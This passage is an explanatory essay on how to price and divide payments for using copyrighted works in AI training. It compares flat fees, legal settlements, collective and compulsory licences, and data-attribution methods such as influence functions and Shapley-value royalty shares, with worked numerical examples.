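The simplest price is a flat fee per work. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins confirmed that it was licensing some of its non-fiction books to an AI company. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, reported a fee of $5,000 per book for a three-year licence. If the author agreed to the licence, author and publisher would split the fee equally. The first of these licences would expire in late 2027.

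A flat fee needs no measurement, and the owner knows in advance what it will receive. But the fee is the same whether the model learned a lot from a book or nothing at all. Venable objects that owners should share in revenue as AI services grow, and argues that one-time buyouts cannot remain the default for music. A three-year term partly addresses this objection because the parties can negotiate a new price when it ends.

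A different figure, about $3,000 per book, comes from a $1.5 billion legal settlement between authors and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, though people often quote it as if it were a market price. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small.

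The settlement paid for past copying from pirate websites. A judge in the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them. Under that ruling, Anthropic would have owed nothing for training on a copy it had bought. American law lets courts award from $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, so the $3,000 reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial, not how much a book improved Claude.

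### Collective licences in music

A collecting society licenses many owners' rights in one contract and divides the income among them. Sweden's society for songwriters and music publishers, Stim, had 113,181 members and paid out 2,658 million Swedish kronor in 2025, according to Stim's *Annual report 2025*. In September 2025 Stim licensed its members' music to an AI company for the first time, as Desmarais (2025) reported. The company, Songfox, is a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.

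The Songfox licence charges for more than training. Stim argues that music creates value when a developer trains on it, when users pay for the service and when the generated songs earn money elsewhere, so it wants payment at each stage. The German society GEMA likewise proposes in *Two components* to charge for both training and the value of what a model generates. Stim's *License for AI services* also requires a new licence whenever the developer retrains the model. This gives the owners a regular chance to renegotiate, which matters because it is hard to remove a song from a model already trained on it.

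The licence started with a deliberately small repertoire. Since 1 June 2026, Stim has managed AI rights as a separate category. No work enters an AI licence unless its creator approves that particular work (Stim, 2026). Members can also take their AI rights elsewhere.

### Compulsory licences, as proposed in India

A compulsory licence lets developers use works without permission if they pay a set royalty. An Indian government committee proposed such a licence for AI training in December 2025. Owners could not refuse, and a government-appointed body would set the royalty as a share of the developer's AI revenue.

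The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper within two months but had not prepared it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile the Delhi High Court ruled in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing such models would become uneconomic if training required licences from multiple sources. That concern doesn't obviously count against the committee's plan, which would need only one licence and one payment.

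A set royalty fixes only the total amount paid to the data owners. Somebody still has to decide how to divide it among them, which is harder.

### Can licences cover millions of works?

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* collects the arguments over licensing at scale. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz contended that paying each owner more than a negligible amount would cost AI developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, feared that licences would be too expensive for all but the largest developers and still be worth almost nothing to each creator. Meta said that nobody could find the owners of casual writing such as online reviews.

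Organisations of copyright owners answered that licences are an ordinary cost of doing business, and that small payments add up over time. The photo agency Getty Images pointed to models that developers had trained entirely on licensed content.

Both sides can be right because they have different kinds of data in mind. Suppose a developer sets aside $1 billion a year. That is $1,000 each for a million songs, but only 5 cents each for 20 billion web pages, which is less than the cost of finding a page's owner. The Copyright Office similarly considered voluntary licences workable where valuable content is available in bulk, as with popular music and stock photographs, or where there are few owners, but not proven for every kind of training. It also suggested that small developers could pay a share of revenue instead of a large sum in advance.

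The office saw an important role for collecting societies, which can replace thousands or even millions of transactions with a manageable number. But owners who set prices together may break antitrust law. American courts have accepted collective licences when users could still deal with individual owners directly. The office asked the Department of Justice for clearer guidance.

Where voluntary licences fail, the office prefers extended collective licensing. Under this system, a society that already represents many owners of one type of work may license all works of that type, except those whose owners opt out. The society negotiates the price. A compulsory licence would instead fix it by law, and the office warned that fixed terms take years to develop and are hard to undo. Few commenters wanted either system, and the office recommended letting the market develop without intervention for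 now.

### Influence functions

None of these prices depends on how much a particular work added to the model. Data attribution is an attempt to measure that contribution by estimating how much particular training data influenced a model or one of its outputs.

The oldest method, influence functions, comes from statistics. It estimates a leave-one-out score without retraining anything. If a developer trained a model on n works, removing work z should raise the model's error on a test case by about

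effect(z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here the gradient ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on z changes as each parameter changes, and ∇L(test) is the gradient for the test case. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the finished model. A work scores highly if learning it moved the parameters in a direction that also reduced the error on the test case. If these scores were used to divide a royalty, the test case would be the generated song.

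Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error on a record z is ½(w − z)². Training on the records 1, 2, 3 and 6 sets w to their average, 3, and the error on a test record of 4 is 0.5. If the developer removes the 6 and retrains, w falls to 2 and the error rises to 2, an increase of 1.5. The formula estimates this increase using only the original model. The gradients are 3 − 4 = −1 for the test record and 3 − 6 = −3 for the removed one, H is 1, and the estimate is ¼ × (−1) × (−3) = 0.75. That is half the true increase, because the formula assumes that removing a record changes the training data only slightly, and the 6 was a quarter of the data. With thousands of records, the estimate would be much closer.

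Large networks cause different problems. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Practical methods must use a much simpler approximation. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. Even a perfect estimate would have the faults of leave-one-out, which gives nothing to two owners whose works are interchangeable.

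### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, estimate Shapley values while the model trains. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each training step as a separate small game:

1. Before training, the developer chooses validation examples on which to judge the model.
2. In each step, the software computes a gradient for every work in the current batch and one for the validation examples.
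3. A work gains credit if its gradient points the same way as the validation gradient, and loses credit if it points the opposite way.
4. The software adds up each work's credit over all the steps.

For the simplest training rule, in which each work pushes the parameters by η times its gradient, the credit for work i in one step is approximately

credit(i) = η · ∇L(val) · ∇L(i) − (η²/2) · ∇L(i)ᵀ · H · Σⱼ ∇L(j)

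H is now the curvature of the validation error, and the sum runs over every work in the batch, including i. The version that takes the least compute uses only the first term. The second term accounts for overlap, because two works that push the model in the same direction improve it slightly less together than the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0, the validation error is ½(w − 1)², and training on a song also moves the parameter towards 1. The gradients of the validation error and the song's training loss are both −1, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The song moves the parameter to 0.1 and reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.405, so its credit is 0.095. If the batch also contains a copy of the song, the parameter moves to 0.2 and the error falls to 0.32. Each version then earns 0.09, and an owner of both earns 0.18, almost twice as much for the same song. Credit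 would be smaller in later steps because the parameter would already be closer to 1.

The result approximates each work's Shapley value in one training run. It does not estimate how good the model would have been if developers had trained it from scratch on other sets of works. GTG-Shapley has the same limitation.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues report that the version that needs the least computation adds almost nothing to training time, which for the first time made attribution possible for the main training stage of a large model. But *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the method does not apply directly to Adam, the training rule that most modern models use. Adam scales each parameter's change according to earlier gradients, so a work's effect depends on those gradients as well as its own.

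In-Run Data Shapley's need for validation examples may be a bigger obstacle to royalties. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that these examples must be available before training begins. A developer could use the method to divide a training fee, but a song that a user generates two years later cannot be among the examples. Influence functions can score such a song after it is generated.

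### What attribution can do for large models

Attribution is getting faster. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents attribution software for large language models that is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier packages. It produces the same scores, so it doesn't make attribution more accurate.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. *DataDignity* (2026) tested whether software could find the document that had supplied the crucial fact in a language model's answer. Some tests disguised the request, added noise, or phrased it indirectly or as role-play. The best new method listed the right document among its top ten candidates 52.2% of the time on average, up from 37.3%, and won in 41 of 45 combinations of model and test condition.

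Even the improved method left the right document out of its top ten almost half the time. A royalty system that paid only the first candidate would pay the wrong document at least that often, and probably much more often. The study also found that simple tests overstate reliability, because a document on the same topic can look like the source without having supplied the fact.

Tracing a fact should be easier than tracing a musical style, because a fact can have a single source. A generated ballad may be influenced slightly by each of 50,000 songs, and the only direct way to check their influence is to retrain the model without some of them. Even this check is unreliable for individual works, as Wang and Jia found with images. Their models were much smaller, but one song among millions has even less effect, so there is little reason to expect scores for songs to be more stable.

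### The Shapley royalty share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the income from each generated work by Shapley value. A model that produces songs has no accuracy to measure, so they use the probability that it would have generated the same output, x:

v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p₀(x)]

p_S is the probability under a model trained on the works of the owners in S as well as public-domain works, and p₀ is the probability under a model trained on public-domain works alone. Suppose two catalogues, P and Q, have the following effects. (Real probabilities are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

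| Licensed catalogues | Probability of the output | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| P | 8 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Q | 2 in 1,000 | 1 |
| P and Q | 8 in 1,000 | 3 |

P adds 3 bits if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Q adds 1 bit if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The owner of P therefore gets 83% of the royalty and the owner of Q gets 17%. Owners whose data has a negative value get nothing.

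The same approach can set the developer's share. Wang, Deng and colleagues add the developer as another player, without whom no model exists. In this example, the developer's Shapley value is 1.67 of the 3 bits, so the developer keeps 56% of the income. If the catalogues did not overlap, it would keep half. But if any one of 100 catalogues could produce the whole value alone, the developer would keep 99%. Owners of interchangeable works would have good reason to reject this part of the proposal and negotiate their share together.

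The experiments involved a few data owners. One set of image models was trained on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and another on the logos of four brands. In both, the artist or brand whose work the image resembled received the largest share. With a language model fine-tuned on five collections of text, a collection of medical abstracts received the most credit for a medical abstract, and proceedings of the European Parliament received a negative score.

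Splitting royalties by relative contribution can pay owners for images their data barely affected. When Wang, Deng and colleagues requested logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which no owner's data contained, the four brands that owned the data received nearly equal shares. The researchers welcome this as a sign that nobody got a disproportionate amount, but each brand would still collect about a quarter of the royalty for a logo it had no part in. Because each share is a fraction of the total contribution, owners who together added 0.01 bits would share as much money as owners who added 10. A fairer rule would reduce the total royalty when the licensed works had little effect.

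The exact calculation would need more than a million models for 20 owners. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a few large owners, and warn that very small sources would get tiny and possibly noisy shares. To reduce computation further, they suggest scoring a random sample of outputs and applying the average shares to all income.

Sampling works well for large owners but poorly for small ones. An owner who deserves credit for 1 output in 100 should appear about 100 times in a sample of 10,000, give or take 10. An owner who deserves credit for 1 output in 100,000 should appear an average of 0.1 times in the same sample. About nine times in ten, that owner would get nothing, and otherwise they would get at least ten times what they were due.

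### Services that promise to pay by attribution

Stim has gone furthest towards using attribution for real payments. Its licence requires the AI company to use an approved outside provider, such as the Swedish start-up Sureel, to estimate which recordings influenced each generated song and by how much. Stim says it shares the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. It shares the money from generated songs by attribution or, where attribution is unreliable, by how the service used the works in its training data. Stim calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and asks for monthly analyses partly to evaluate the technology.

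Several North American companies have followed. In July 2026 SOCAN, a Canadian society with over 200,000 members, approved the start-up Musical AI as an attribution provider, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) suggests that payment will come later than tracking. Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution, a distributor of independent music, announced a similar partnership the same month. In November Symphonic also licensed music to Sonilo, an AI company, although Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) notes open questions about royalties, consent and creative control.

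The public announcements include no figures for what any songwriter has received through attribution. They show that collecting societies are willing to try attribution, but not that the people paid this way would be satisfied with the results.

### Near-duplicates and songs made to score well

A drug company could raise its Shapley value by copying its own data, and Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their royalty shares could be manipulated the same way. In music, most near-duplicates are made without any intent to cheat. Thousands of songs use the same chords and rhythms, and artists constantly record covers.

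Suppose 1,000 similar ballads teach a model a style that earns €1,000, and any one of them would have been enough. The Shapley value gives each ballad €1. If somebody then uploads another 1,000 ballads in the same style, each of the 2,000 ballads gets 50 cents. The newcomer collects €500 without improving the model, and the original songwriters' total payment falls from €1,000 to €500.

A drug consortium can prevent this by checking who its members are, but a music distributor accepts songs from many people, and an AI model can write a ballad for a few cents. Software can detect exact copies, but it is much harder to exclude new songs written to resemble whatever users request most. Wang, Deng and colleagues assume that data owners are honest, but mention that a dishonest one might add AI-generated images to its collection.

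Equal payment per work has a similar weakness. If a €1 million pot pays €10 for each of 100,000 songs, anyone who can make an acceptable song for less than €10 has a reason to submit as many as possible. The remedies are simpler, though. A society can require proof of human authorship, limit the number of works per member, or count only songs that have earned money elsewhere. Stim's approval of individual works and its small initial repertoire should keep the problem manageable for now, but would protect less well if the licence opened to everyone.

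### Who runs the measurement

Every member of the AISB project received the model and could test it. A songwriter who licenses music gets neither the model nor a list of the other works it was trained on. The developer that pays the songwriter also holds the training records and logs all the outputs.

This matters most if the score affects the total. A developer that paid only for outputs strongly influenced by licensed data would benefit from a method that found little such influence. Using an approved outside provider, as in Stim's licence, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the provider depends on the developer for the outputs it analyses. Like Apheris, Sureel also has its own commercial interest, in its case getting more licensees to use its technology.

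Owners can avoid most of this conflict by fixing the total payment separately, for instance as a percentage of the service's revenue. The developer then pays the same however the owners divide the money, so it gains nothing by distorting their shares unless it owns some of the music. The society can choose which outputs the provider analyses, and a second provider can check a sample.

Attribution is also much easier when a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question. The system can record which article it retrieved, so a publisher can charge for each use without estimating anything about training. The developer still keeps the log, but an auditor can check it far more easily than an influence score.

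### Scoring catalogues instead of single works

Defenders of attribution can reply that scores don't need to be accurate for every song, because errors partly cancel in a large group. Suppose each song in a catalogue has a true effect of 1 unit, and its estimated score has a random error of about 20 units. The estimate for one song is useless, but the true effects of 10,000 songs add up to 10,000 units. If the errors are independent, the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of songs, so it is about 2,000 units, or 20% of the total effect. For a million songs, it is about 2% of the total.

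The argument holds for random errors, but some errors are systematic. If a method gives too much credit to songs that only sound like the output, as *DataDignity* found with documents on the same topic, adding more songs will not correct the error. For a few very large catalogues, a developer could check the estimates directly by training small models with and without each catalogue.

Scoring groups also doesn't determine how to divide the money within each group. A record label that receives €500,000 for its catalogue has to divide it among its artists by some other rule, such as equal shares or past sales. So the scores can determine how much one label gets compared with another, but payments to individual songwriters are no more precise than they would be from a pool.

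### The case for pooled payment

Venable makes the best case for imperfect attribution, arguing that it "need only be fit-for-purpose" because music societies already divide money using samples, proxies and negotiated rules. But the comparison supports pooled payment at least as well, because a pool is a cheaper proxy. Attribution is therefore worth using only if it improves on a pool by enough to cover its own cost.

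If 100,000 songs split €1 million equally, each gets €10. If payment is based on attribution instead, and scoring, audits and disputes use up a fifth of the pot, an average song gets only €8. A song's owner then gains from attribution only if the song deserves more than 1.25 times the average. The measurement also has to be good enough to identify such songs, and it currently isn't for single works.

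The main objection to a pool is that owners of the most valuable works may leave. If a song is worth €1,000 to a developer and the pool pays €10, its owner does better to keep it out and negotiate separately. As these owners leave, the pool becomes less attractive to developers, and the payments fall. Stim's members choose work by work, so they can easily keep their most valuable works out.

A mixed system would probably work better. Large catalogues can negotiate their own prices, using attribution as one piece of evidence. Their attribution scores are the most reliable, and the sums are large enough to justify an audit. Everyone else can share a pool, which a collecting society divides equally or by earnings elsewhere. Stim's equal split of training money already works like this. Its monthly analyses could show whether attribution gives consistent results for whole catalogues before much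 money depends on it.
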